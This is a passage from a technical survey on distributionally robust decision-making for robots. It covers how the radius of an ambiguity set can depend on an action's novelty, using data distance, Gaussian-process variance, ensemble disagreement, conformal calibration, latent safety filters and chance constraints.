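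Average distance is not zero at a past plan, because the forecast for that plan also uses results from all the others, and each adjustment adds model error. An untried plan can therefore have a smaller average distance than a tried one. If 90 past plans are at 0 and 10 are at 10, the average distance is 9 for a plan at 10 but only 5 for an untried plan at 5. This ranking makes sense if the dynamics are linear, because data on both sides of 5 then determine what happens there. If they are not linear, the plan at 5 may be riskier, and the nearest-data radius is safer because it assumes only smoothness.

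A planner can still optimize with nearest distance, even though it is generally not convex. If the penalty is L · ε(x) with the same L for every action and the loss is convex in the action, the planner can solve one convex problem for each tried action, using that action's records as the centre, and keep the best solution. With a million records, this takes a lot of computation. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the minimum over data points with a smooth approximation, so that a planner can reduce the distance by following its slope. As the smoothing decreases, a search that minimizes this distance alone ends up at a data point.

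*Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data* (Bertsimas and McCord, 2018) uses a weighted average distance, with the same weights as the forecast. Equal weights give the average distance, and putting all the weight on the closest case gives the nearest distance. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups, and its forecast is the average cost in the new action's group. The robust cost is the forecast plus penalties for sampling error and for the average distance to the cases in the group. The weights are constant within a group, so the distance penalty is convex there, and the planner can solve a separate problem for each group.

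Bertsimas and McCord prove that, with suitable constants, this robust cost is an upper limit on the true expected cost of every action at once. Because the limit concerns expected cost, not the whole distribution, its main sampling term falls roughly like 1/√n for n cases in a group, whatever the dimension of the outcome. In a simulated pricing problem with five products and 2,000 past records, adding the penalties to a random forest, which averages many trees, raised expected revenue by $270 on average. In a test on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, which used data from 4,000 real patients with simulated past doses and responses, the penalties lowered the mean squared error of the recommended doses by 2.2% for a single tree and 8.6% for a random forest.

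The proof assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the past decisions and their outcomes. If one did, the data can be misleading even for a decision at distance zero from them. For example, if a shop charged €15 only in the weeks before Christmas, its records at €15 would overstate demand at that price in March.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) uses the average distance to the ten nearest records as a penalty in offline reinforcement learning. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the penalty raised the score from 80 to 99 and reduced the standard deviation across five runs from 22 to 5. It made little difference on two other robots. But the method penalizes only state-action pairs already in the data, by lowering their rewards during training. The experiments therefore test the effect of penalizing isolated records more than that of penalizing actions nobody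 has tried.

### Distance that depends on direction

Micheli and colleagues' ε₁ reflects the largest error of M̂ over all directions, so one poorly tested control input enlarges the radius for changes in all the others. A linear model can give a more precise radius that depends on direction.

Let φ be a list of numbers describing an action, and suppose the outcome is φᵀθ + e. Here θ is an unknown list of coefficients, φᵀθ is the sum of each feature times its coefficient, and e is normal noise with a known standard deviation σ. The data consist of past actions φ₁, …, φ_N, chosen without regard to the noise, and their outcomes. Define the matrix

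Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

1. The least-squares estimate θ̂ has the error θ̂ − θ = Λ⁻¹ · Σ φᵢeᵢ.
2. The error in the predicted mean for a new action φ is φᵀ(θ̂ − θ). Its variance is σ² · φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, because each eᵢ has variance σ² and the noise terms are independent.
3. Because the noise distribution is known, the nominal and true distributions differ only by a shift, and the Wasserstein distance between them is the size of this error.

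The radius is therefore a constant b times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). To cover every action at once, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the action from the random error:

|φᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΛ(θ̂ − θ) )

The last factor does not depend on φ, just as the random errors in Micheli and colleagues' proof do not depend on the plan. With two features, this factor stays below 2.45σ with 95% probability, so b = 2.45σ gives uniform coverage. Covering a single action chosen in advance would require only b = 1.96σ.

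Suppose a robot has two motors, and the record contains 100 trials at (1, 0) and 4 trials at (0, 1). Λ then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Action | Past trials | Nearest distance | Average distance | √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 2 | 3.12 | 1.5 |

The untried actions (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the nearest record, but the radius for (0, 3) is five times as large, because the data contain much less information about the second motor. The untried action (3, 0) even has a smaller radius than (0, 1), which the robot has tried four times. Actions with the same radius form an ellipse, stretched along the direction with more data. This elliptical radius is convex in φ. Bertsimas and McCord note that linear models often lead to second-order cone problems,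 which standard software can solve.

The small radius at (3, 0) is justified only if the average outcome is linear in the motor settings. Suppose σ is 1 and the average outcome is actually the square of the first motor's setting, so it is 1 at (1, 0) and 9 at (3, 0). The linear model fits the 100 trials at (1, 0) well but predicts about 3 at (3, 0). That is an error of about 6, while the radius is 2.45 × 0.3 = 0.73. No number of further trials at (1, 0) would reveal the mistake. Gaussian processes, which the next section covers, allow for curved relationships.

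### When the outcome jumps

Suppose a robot pushes a box towards the edge of a table, 50 cm away. The table is 75 cm high, and the outcome is how far the box falls. The records cover pushes of up to 48 cm, and the box has never fallen. With c = 2 and s = 0.3, a push of 51 cm is 3 cm from the nearest record, so its radius is 6.3. The worst average fall in the ambiguity set is therefore 6.3 cm, but the actual fall is 75 cm.

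Raising c does not fix this. Pushes of 49.99 cm and 50.01 cm have outcomes 75 cm apart, which requires c to be at least 3,750, and a closer pair would require a larger c. Running trials right up to the edge does not help either, because with a record at 49.99 cm, the radius at 50.01 cm would be only 0.34. Average-distance and elliptical radii also fail, because a linear model fitted to the recorded pushes predicts no fall at any distance. If the robot has a reason to push the box further, its optimizer may well choose a push beyond the edge.

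Random variation can turn the jump into a steep slope. If the actual push varies around the intended one with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the chance of a fall rises smoothly near the edge, and c = 60 is large enough. But the radius then reaches 75 cm only 1.25 cm from the nearest record, so beyond that distance the set allows a fall with probability 1, even in gaps between records in the middle of the table, where a fall is practically impossible. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large, even for a function that is nearly constant everywhere else. It replaces the largest slope with an average one. An average is less suitable here because an optimizer may choose an action where the slope is far above average.

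Data alone cannot supply a safe value of c. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that data can give a lower bound, because the constant is the largest slope over the whole space. Knuth and colleagues estimate the constant by repeatedly sampling batches of point pairs, recording the steepest slope in each batch, and fitting a distribution to these slopes. They use the upper end of that distribution as the estimate. Their confidence level is exact only as the number of pairs per batch approaches infinity, and the samples must come from the whole domain in which the robot will plan.

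*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests using the same method with an offline dataset. In the box example, every slope in such a dataset is zero, so the method cannot infer the edge from it.

Suh and colleagues also suggest using slopes in the data to put confidence bounds on the constant in their error bound, but note that the constant is generally difficult to obtain without structural knowledge of the system. In the box example, knowing where the table ends would let a planner treat pushes beyond 50 cm as a separate region and ignore records from the other side. Without that knowledge, a count-based set remains valid because it infers nothing about one push from another. But it contains every distribution for any push the robot has not tried, so it offers no way to distinguish a push of 47.9 cm from one of 51 cm.

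## Radii from learned uncertainty estimates

A robot's camera almost never captures the same image twice. Even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, so the count is zero for practically every state. Distance between raw images also helps little, because moving a lamp changes most pixels while a crack in a cup changes only a few. World models for such robots therefore use a neural network, the encoder, to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state. They then predict how the latent state changes with each action. To size an ambiguity set around such a prediction, the planner needs a learned estimate of how wrong the prediction might be.

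### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process treats the unknown link between actions and average outcomes as a random function. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies in advance how closely the outcomes at two actions should agree, which usually falls with the distance between them. Let y be the list of past outcomes, K the kernel values for every pair of past actions, k(x) the kernel values between a new action x and each past one, σ² the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. The prediction for x then has the mean and variance

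μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ · y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ · k(x)

Suppose the data consist of a single exact record at 0, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)² / (2h²)), where the length scale h is roughly the distance over which outcomes stay similar. The variance at x is then 1 − exp(−x²/h²).

| Distance from the record | Standard deviation if h = 1 | Standard deviation if h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
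| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A planner can use b · √v(x) as a radius. If the kernel is right and the noise distribution is known, b can take the values given earlier for normal errors, 1.96 for one action chosen in advance and 4.06 for 1,000 actions.

Unlike a linear model, a Gaussian process can allow for curvature. In the earlier two-motor example, the true average outcome at (3, 0) was 9, and the linear model's radius there was far too small. A Gaussian process with h = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 5 predicts a value close to 0 there, about 9 too low, but its radius of 9.7 covers the error. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the radius would be only 1.9.

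The choice of kernel therefore matters a lot, and data may not correct a bad choice. The formula for v(x) does not include the past outcomes y, so even very surprising outcomes leave the variance unchanged unless the planner uses them to refit the kernel. Refitting usually means choosing the kernel settings that make the recorded outcomes most likely. In the earlier box example, where no recorded push ended in a fall, the best-fitting prior variance is zero, so the radius for a push beyond the edge is also zero.

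Wu and Ning (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Mixture of Gaussian Processes*, build ambiguity sets from these formulas. Their system has known linear dynamics plus an unknown disturbance that depends on the state and may have several modes. A single Gaussian process models such a disturbance poorly, so they fit one per mode. The set for each mode contains every distribution on a bounded range whose mean equals the predicted mean and whose variance is at most v. The full set is a weighted combination of these sets. The controller limits the conditional value-at-risk of the next state over the full set. Its running cost was 17% lower than that of ordinary Gaussian-process control in a numerical example and 4% lower on a simulated quadrotor.

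Wu and Ning's set is wider where data on the disturbance are scarce, but it depends only on the current state, so all actions available in that state get sets of the same size. The set also excludes the true distribution whenever the predicted mean is wrong.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained to make the same prediction, using the same data or random samples of it, but starting from different random weights. The spread of their predictions is the uncertainty estimate. It should be small where data are plentiful, and it is larger where data are scarce because the networks extrapolate in different ways.

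If each network predicts a distribution, the estimate should separate disagreement from ordinary noise. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the networks' distributions) − average of H(each network's distribution)

Here H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. They use H(p) = −log Σ p² for discrete outcomes and replace the sum with an integral for continuous ones. If two networks both predict a fair coin, both terms are 0.69 and u is 0. If one is certain of heads and the other of tails, the first term is still 0.69, but the second is 0, so u is 0.69. More data could show which of the two certain networks is right, but it would not make a fair coin predictable.

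*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes two early ways to use such estimates in offline reinforcement learning. MOPO (2020) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward at each simulated step, while MOReL (2020) ends a simulated sequence in a penalty state once it leaves the region where the model's estimated uncertainty is low. MOPO's penalty has the same form as the worst case over a set whose radius depends on novelty, but it bounds that worst case only if the uncertainty estimate is at least as large as the model's actual error.

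Nothing about an ensemble ensures this. If f₁, …, f_M are the networks' predictions, f̄ their average and y the true value, then

average of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The spread is the last term, and it does not measure the error the networks share. If five networks predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 and the true value is 20, the average squared error is 100.4, of which the spread accounts for 0.4. In the box example, networks trained only on pushes of up to 48 cm would probably all predict no fall at 51 cm.

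Khan and Šiljak measured how badly this can go wrong. They used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a fixed image encoder extracts, on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained an ensemble of three networks, and a separate network that estimates the block's position from the latent state, to measure errors in physical units. They then changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change.

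| Change | Physical error | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |

A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of these. At an alarm threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of unchanged runs, disagreement triggered alarms in only 2% of the runs on the slippery floor.

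This seems to be because the networks had learned to ignore how the block moves from one frame to the next. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all motion, the prediction error changed by at most a few per cent. The training data contained only one level of friction, and on that floor the block moved only while the robot touched it, so using its motion would have improved the predictions little. More networks of the same kind would also ignore motion. The three networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, but the published model ignored motion too.

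A slippery floor is a change in the environment, though, rather than an unfamiliar action, so Shi and Chi's separate fixed radius, described earlier, is a more natural defence against it than any estimate based on the model's inputs. Another of Khan and Šiljak's results is more worrying for novelty-dependent radii. When they gave the model action sequences unlike those in its training data, the physical error was 2.6 times as large by the tenth imagined step, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. A radius proportional to disagreement would have grown by 20% when a 160% increase was needed.

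Disagreement did track physical error for short predictions under familiar conditions. Their rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different problem with long predictions in Dreamer, a widely used family of latent world models. In four simulated control tasks, they started imagined sequences from unfamiliar states. Disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even though the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined sequences appeared to drift back towards familiar latent states, where the networks agree. The sequences also systematically overestimated rewards, plausibly because the familiar states came from a trained policy that performed well. A planner that adds up penalties along such a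 sequence would penalize the first unfamiliar steps but add very little for the rest.

Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, so the effect may depend on the type of model. Berger and colleagues describe their visual evidence for the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

### Distance in feature space

A planner can also measure how far a latent state lies from those in the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If the training features have mean m and covariance matrix S, the distance of a new feature vector f is

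d(f) = √( (f − m)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (f − m) )

The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the usual spread in its direction. If one feature normally varies by 10 and another by 0.1, a deviation of 1 counts as 0.1 for the first feature and 10 for the second. The planner can also fit a density model to the features and treat states with low density as unfamiliar. Either score takes little compute and can replace the distance between actions in the nearest-data radius.

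The resulting radius is valid only if similar features lead to similar outcomes. The encoder may not ensure this, since a wet floor can look almost the same as a dry one but lead to different outcomes.

A score for the predicted state alone can also miss unfamiliar actions, because a world model may predict a familiar state after an unfamiliar action. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car. Their training data contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the danger zone, so a filter could recognize danger only by its unfamiliarity. The filter caught 56% of unsafe states with a density score for the predicted latent state, 87% with a density score for the latent state and action together, and 95% with ensemble disagreement. So ensembles can work well when the danger lies in a part of the input space that the training data doesn't cover.

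### Conformal calibration

None of these estimates comes with a reliable scale. Conformal calibration sets the scale using held-out data. The decision-maker sets aside T cases that played no part in training, computes the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The radius is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (T + 1) · (1 − β), rounded up

1. Suppose the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the T + 1 ranks.
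2. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest held-out error is therefore at least k / (T + 1), which is at least 1 − β.

With 99 held-out cases and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th smallest error. With the same target and fewer than 19 cases, the required rank k is larger than the number of cases T, so the only valid radius is infinite. The proof does not assume normal errors, a correct kernel or a smooth outcome.

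The decision-maker can make the radius depend on novelty by dividing each held-out error by an uncertainty estimate u(x), such as ensemble disagreement, and calibrating the ratios. If q is the k-th smallest ratio, the radius at x is q · u(x). Calibration corrects the overall scale of the radii, but their relative sizes still depend entirely on u.

Guo applies the method to ambiguity sets built from two models. One predicts the outcome distribution, which serves as the centre, and the other predicts the radius from features such as the sample size and the volatility of the data. Each case is a whole decision problem with its own data and true distribution. For each held-out problem, Guo subtracts the predicted radius from the actual Wasserstein error of the centre, then uses the k-th smallest difference to correct the radius on new problems. Computing these errors requires the true distribution,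 so the held-out problems must be simulated unless the decision-maker has an upper bound on each error.

In simulated portfolio problems, the correction raised the share of sets that contained the true distribution from 80.9% to 95.3%, measured with a numerical approximation to the Wasserstein distance, but it did not improve the decisions. A further test used 1,000 new problems of each of four types, again with a target of 95%.

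| Test problems | Sets containing the true distribution |
|---|---|
| Similar to the calibration problems | 94.7% |
| Conditions below the range in the data | 91.0% |
| Conditions above the range in the data | 76.2% |
| Deliberately wrong predictive model | 19.4% |

The last three types violate exchangeability, so they do not contradict the theorem. They are also the cases where a decision-maker most needs a wide set.

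Even without such a change, the guarantee holds only on average over cases. In Guo's newsvendor test of 25,000 problems, 95.5% of the sets contained the true distribution, but this share ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across groups with different demand distributions and sample sizes.

An optimizer can turn this unevenness into a systematic failure. Suppose 96% of a robot's recorded actions are routine, with errors below 1, and the other 4% are unusual, with errors of around 10. With plenty of held-out cases, the 95% radius is below 1. The set then covers 95% of cases like those in the record but none of the unusual actions, so coverage is close to zero when the optimizer picks an unusual action because the model overrates it. Coverage can also fail when all the actions are equally familiar, as in the earlier example of 1,000 equally good actions.

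Calibrating on the largest error among all available actions in each held-out case would solve this, at least for new cases of the same kind. But it requires knowing the outcome of every action, including ones nobody took, which is realistic only in a simulator. Calibrating on the optimizer's past choices is easier, but a new radius changes which actions it chooses, so its future choices may not resemble the calibration data. Guo's sets do not address the problem, because their radius varies between decision problems but not between actions within one.

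### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Several recent robotics methods apply these estimates to latent safety filters. A safety filter checks each action that the robot's main controller proposes and lets a backup controller take over if the action looks too dangerous. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, is positive for safe latent states z and negative for failures. The safety value V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can:

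V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. The filter steps in when V(z′) for the proposed action is at or below a threshold. Because the filter learns V from imagined sequences, a mistake in the world model can make a dangerous action look safe. In another example from Seo and colleagues, an imagined car that drove into an obstacle missing from the training data reappeared in a safe place.

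The UNISafe filter treats any prediction as a failure if the ensemble's disagreement u exceeds a cutoff ε. It does this by replacing ℓ(z) with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ · (ε − u), where κ is a positive constant. Since V accounts for future states, the robot also avoids actions that would later force it into unfamiliar situations. The filter applies a threshold rather than optimizing over a set, but it works like a radius that is zero up to the cutoff and large enough to include failure beyond it.

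Conformal calibration on held-out sequences sets the cutoff and guarantees that familiar sequences will rarely exceed it, but it does not guarantee that unfamiliar ones will exceed it. In the simulated car test, raising the cutoff by 0.3 made the filter catch 43% of unsafe states instead of 95%.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that ignores uncertainty, across 1,000 random starting positions.

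| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe overrode the main controller about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. When Seo and colleagues used a measure that mixes disagreement with ordinary noise, the failure rate was slightly lower, at 18%, but the robot left the task unfinished in 28% of runs.

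### Resizing the set from observed errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a car that enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the cutoff until the car crashed. Their own filter relies on errors that the robot has already observed. At each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new image. The distance between the two is the error e. The filter then evaluates the next action by its worst safety value over a ball of latent states:

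lowest V(z) over all z within distance q of the predicted next state

This is an optimization over a set of latent states, which the filter carries out approximately by following the slope of V. The ball's centre moves with the proposed action. Its radius q is a quantile of past errors, and the filter adjusts the level of that quantile after every step:

new α = old α + λ · (target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and the radius is the (1 − α) quantile. With the target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05 that Cao and Bansal use, each miss lowers α by 0.04, which raises the quantile level, and each success raises α by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. A maximum radius, calibrated on held-out sequences, keeps the ball from including meaningless latent states, and the filter starts at that maximum.

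The method comes with a guarantee for new sequences that are exchangeable with the calibration sequences. With probability 95% for the settings in their simulated robot-arm test, the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.85 / (0.05 · T)

where T is the number of steps. For a sequence of 100 steps, this is 47%. The guarantee therefore allows the set to miss almost half the time, and the misses could all fall at the most dangerous moments. Cao and Bansal also note that the filter's own interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no recovery manoeuvres.

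The practical results are better than the guarantee suggests. As soon as the car entered the slippery zone, the observed error rose sharply, the ball expanded, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal then ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded successes and failures under four filters and counted how many failures each filter prevented. Both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

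UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in a simulated test with mismatched timing and delayed images, but it often left the task unfinished. The main weakness of Cao and Bansal's filter is that it responds to an error only after measuring it. Its radius depends on recent errors and is the same for every action the robot might take next, so the filter adds no extra caution for an untried action until the robot has begun to carry it out.

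### A learned worst case

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, optimize over a set of distributions. Their filter, LUCID, changes the safety value to

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(z, a) of E_p[V(z′)] ] }

This is structured like robust value iteration, with a separate set for each latent state and action. The set 𝒫(z, a) contains distributions p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖p₀) from the model's prediction p₀ is at most a calibrated limit, and which give little probability to latent states that a density model rates as unfamiliar. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate each limit using the largest score in each held-out sequence, so the limit covers all the steps of a similar new sequence at once.

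Searching the whole set is impractical, so a second network learns to shift the predicted distribution to lower the safety value as much as possible. Penalties make shifts outside the set less likely but do not rule them out. The search can miss the worst case, so the safety value is not a guaranteed bound.

UNISafe counts unfamiliar latent states as failures, whereas LUCID's second condition on the set largely excludes them from the worst case. Seo and Bajcsy exclude them because the second network would otherwise find latent states that correspond to nothing physical. Their main simulated task was to slide one block off another onto a third, with hidden variations in mass and friction. These are the results over 2,000 runs with one of the main controllers they tried.

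| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average prediction only | 45% | 54% |
| LUCID without the familiarity condition | 0% | 43% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% |

Without the familiarity condition, the filter was so conservative that the robot never completed the task. A set based on plain distance between latent states also performed poorly. For a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses, a calibrated ball under this distance caused the filter to label 79% of safe states unsafe, compared with 4% for LUCID. On a real robot arm that serves a fried egg from a spatula, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

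LUCID's divergence limit is the same for every action, but its ambiguity set can still vary in width. For a normal prediction with standard deviation σ, a limit of ε lets the mean shift by up to σ · √(2ε) if the variance stays the same. With ε = 0.5, that is one standard deviation. Because the shift is proportional to σ, the set is five times as wide where the predicted standard deviation is five times as large. This helps with variation that the training data contain, such as differences in friction, but the model may wrongly predict a small spread for an action unlike anything in the data.

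Of the three filters, only UNISafe uses an estimate designed to rise when the proposed action is unfamiliar, and it only compares that estimate with a cutoff. The two filters that optimize over a set don't use ensemble disagreement to set the radius for each action, so their results don't show how well such a radius would work.

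## Limits on the probability of harm

Most of the bounds so far concern an expected cost, which can hide a rare disaster. An action that saves 1 unit of cost each time but causes a loss of 50 once in 100 uses is still worthwhile on average. Safety rules often limit the frequency of the disaster instead. A chance constraint requires the probability of a bad event to stay at or below a limit α. With an action-dependent set, an action x passes only if

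P(harm) ≤ α for every P in 𝒫(x)

The optimizer then chooses the action with the best objective value among those that pass. If the sets have uniform coverage, every action that passes has a true probability of harm of at most α, regardless of how the optimizer chooses among them.

The limit α doesn't account for the permitted probability δ that at least one set misses its true distribution. Harm can follow from such a miss, or it can occur with probability at most α when there is no miss, so its overall probability is at most α + δ. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, this bound is 6%, mostly because of δ. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Comden, Zamzam and Bernstein, 2021) criticizes many data-driven methods because the user has to choose how often the constraint itself may fail, here δ, with little guidance, and because nothing necessarily limits how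 badly it fails.

### Total variation: the radius uses up the risk limit

Let p₀(x) be the nominal probability of harm and ρ(x) the radius of a total variation set.

1. By the definition of total variation distance, no distribution in the set can give harm a probability above p₀(x) + ρ(x).
2. A distribution that moves probability ρ(x) from safe outcomes to a harmful one reaches this limit. If less than ρ(x) is left to move, harm becomes certain.

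The worst-case probability of harm is therefore min{1, p₀(x) + ρ(x)}, and for α below 1 the constraint becomes

p₀(x) ≤ α − ρ(x)

The model's predicted probability of harm for an action x can be at most α − ρ(x), the risk limit minus the radius. If ρ(x) is above α, the planner must reject the action even if the model predicts no harm.

A fixed radius leaves the same allowance for every action. Take a limit of 1% and two actions:

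| Action | Nominal probability of harm | Worst case with a fixed radius of 0.5% | Own radius | Worst case with own radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |

The fixed radius rejects the familiar action and accepts the unfamiliar one. The action-dependent radii reverse both decisions.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) defines the distance as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the distance used here, so its adjusted limit contains half the radius. If a planner halves a radius that was already measured with the distance used here, it sets the limit too high for every action.

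Ratio-based distances such as chi-square also amount to an ordinary chance constraint with a stricter limit. To compare how strict that limit becomes, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2, and found the smallest set of each type that contains all 25. For a risk limit of 1%, the total variation set needs a radius of 0.24, which leaves no allowed probability of violation, while the chi-square set tightens the limit to 0.03%.

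Heinlein and colleagues recommend a different set for low risk limits. It contains every distribution that gives each event at most M times its nominal probability, so the allowance is α/M. In their example, M is 2.05 and the allowance is 0.49%. The allowance never reaches zero, which is a weakness for unfamiliar actions. Like a chi-square set, this one excludes any harm with a nominal probability of zero, however large M is, so the nominal distribution has to be wide enough to include the harm. In the example, its standard deviation is 2.03, larger than that of any of the 25 distributions. A planner using this set should therefore give unfamiliar actions a wider nominal distribution as well as a larger M.

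### Wasserstein: the radius sets a safety margin

A Wasserstein set also accounts for how far an action's outcomes are from harm. Suppose all nominal outcomes of an action lie at distance d from the unsafe region.

1. Probability mass has to travel at least d to become unsafe.
2. If a share q of the mass becomes unsafe, the average distance moved is at least q · d. The set allows an average of at most ε(x), so q is at most ε(x)/d.
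3. Moving exactly that share to the nearest unsafe point reaches the limit.

The worst-case probability of harm is min{1, ε(x)/d}. To keep it at or below α, the action needs a margin of

d ≥ ε(x)/α

With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, the margin is 2, a hundred times the radius. A car whose model is off by 2 centimetres on average must therefore plan to stop 2 metres short of a wall, because all of the error could fall in 1% of cases, at 2 metres each. On an unfamiliar surface, where the ambiguity radius is 10 centimetres, the margin is 10 metres.

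Real predictions are spread out, so the nominal outcomes lie at different distances from the unsafe region. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) gives the exact condition for a nominal distribution made of N recorded outcomes. The constraint holds if and only if the distances from the unsafe region to the αN nearest outcomes add up to at least ε · N. With 1,000 outcomes, a radius of ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, the ten nearest outcomes must have a total distance of at least 20, or 2 on average. The condition works only for a positive radius. At a radius of zero, every action satisfies it, including one whose recorded outcomes were all unsafe, so a planner whose radius can reach zero needs a separate check.

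Chen and colleagues use the same radius ε for all decisions, but they prove the condition for one decision at a time, so a radius ε(x) that depends on the decision can replace it. Finding the best action is NP-hard even without ambiguity. They rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer program with one binary variable for each recorded outcome. When the uncertain quantity enters the safety conditions separately from the action, the radius is a separate term in a linear constraint, so a convex radius such as average distance adds no new nonconvexity. In their other formulation, the radius is multiplied by a term that depends on the action, which can make the problem harder.

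The required margin depends heavily on the type of set. Comden and colleagues use the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. For a linear safety condition, the mean must then lie at least √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations from the limit. That is about 10 standard deviations for α = 1%, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. The margin grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α. The formula assumes the mean and covariance are correct, so Comden and colleagues add a correction for estimating them from a limited sample.

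*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any of the probability mass can move, rather than how far it moves on average. With a radius of 0.02, any margin above 0.02 is enough. This is a much stronger assumption. If a sensor fault causes an error of 10 metres in 0.1% of cases, the average movement is 1 centimetre, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 10 metres.

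Cherenson and colleagues' safety filter simulates many runs and counts those that fail or come close to failing, with the radius setting how close is close enough to count. It uses this count to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure, and it switches to a backup controller at the latest time that keeps the limit low enough. They tested the filter on several models, including a racing car and an F-16 fighter jet. More simulated runs make the count more precise but cannot show whether the simulator is accurate for an unfamiliar manoeuvre. Protection against simulator errors has to come from the radius, which is fixed. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the radius is known and suggest tuning it if it is not.

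Fixed radii remain common. *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs* (2026) uses one radius for all decisions. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026), the ambiguity grows further into the future, but equally for every plan, because the planned controls only shift the distribution. This is reasonable when the effect of the controls is known and only the disturbances are uncertain, but it would understate the risk of an unfamiliar plan whose effects the model might mispredict.

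### Limiting the average of the worst cases

A chance constraint counts a scratch and a fatal crash equally if both are classed as harmful. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also reflects severity. Let g(x, z) be positive when outcome z is harmful and larger when the harm is worse. Here β is a share of outcomes, and CVaR_β is the average of g over the worst share β. If CVaR_β is zero or less, the probability of harm is at most β, because a higher probability would make g positive throughout the worst share, and its average would be positive too.

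The earlier bound for a 5% tail is a special case of one that follows from a standard formula:

CVaR_β = min over t of [ t + E[ max(g − t, 0) ] / β ]

1. Set t to its best value under the nominal distribution.
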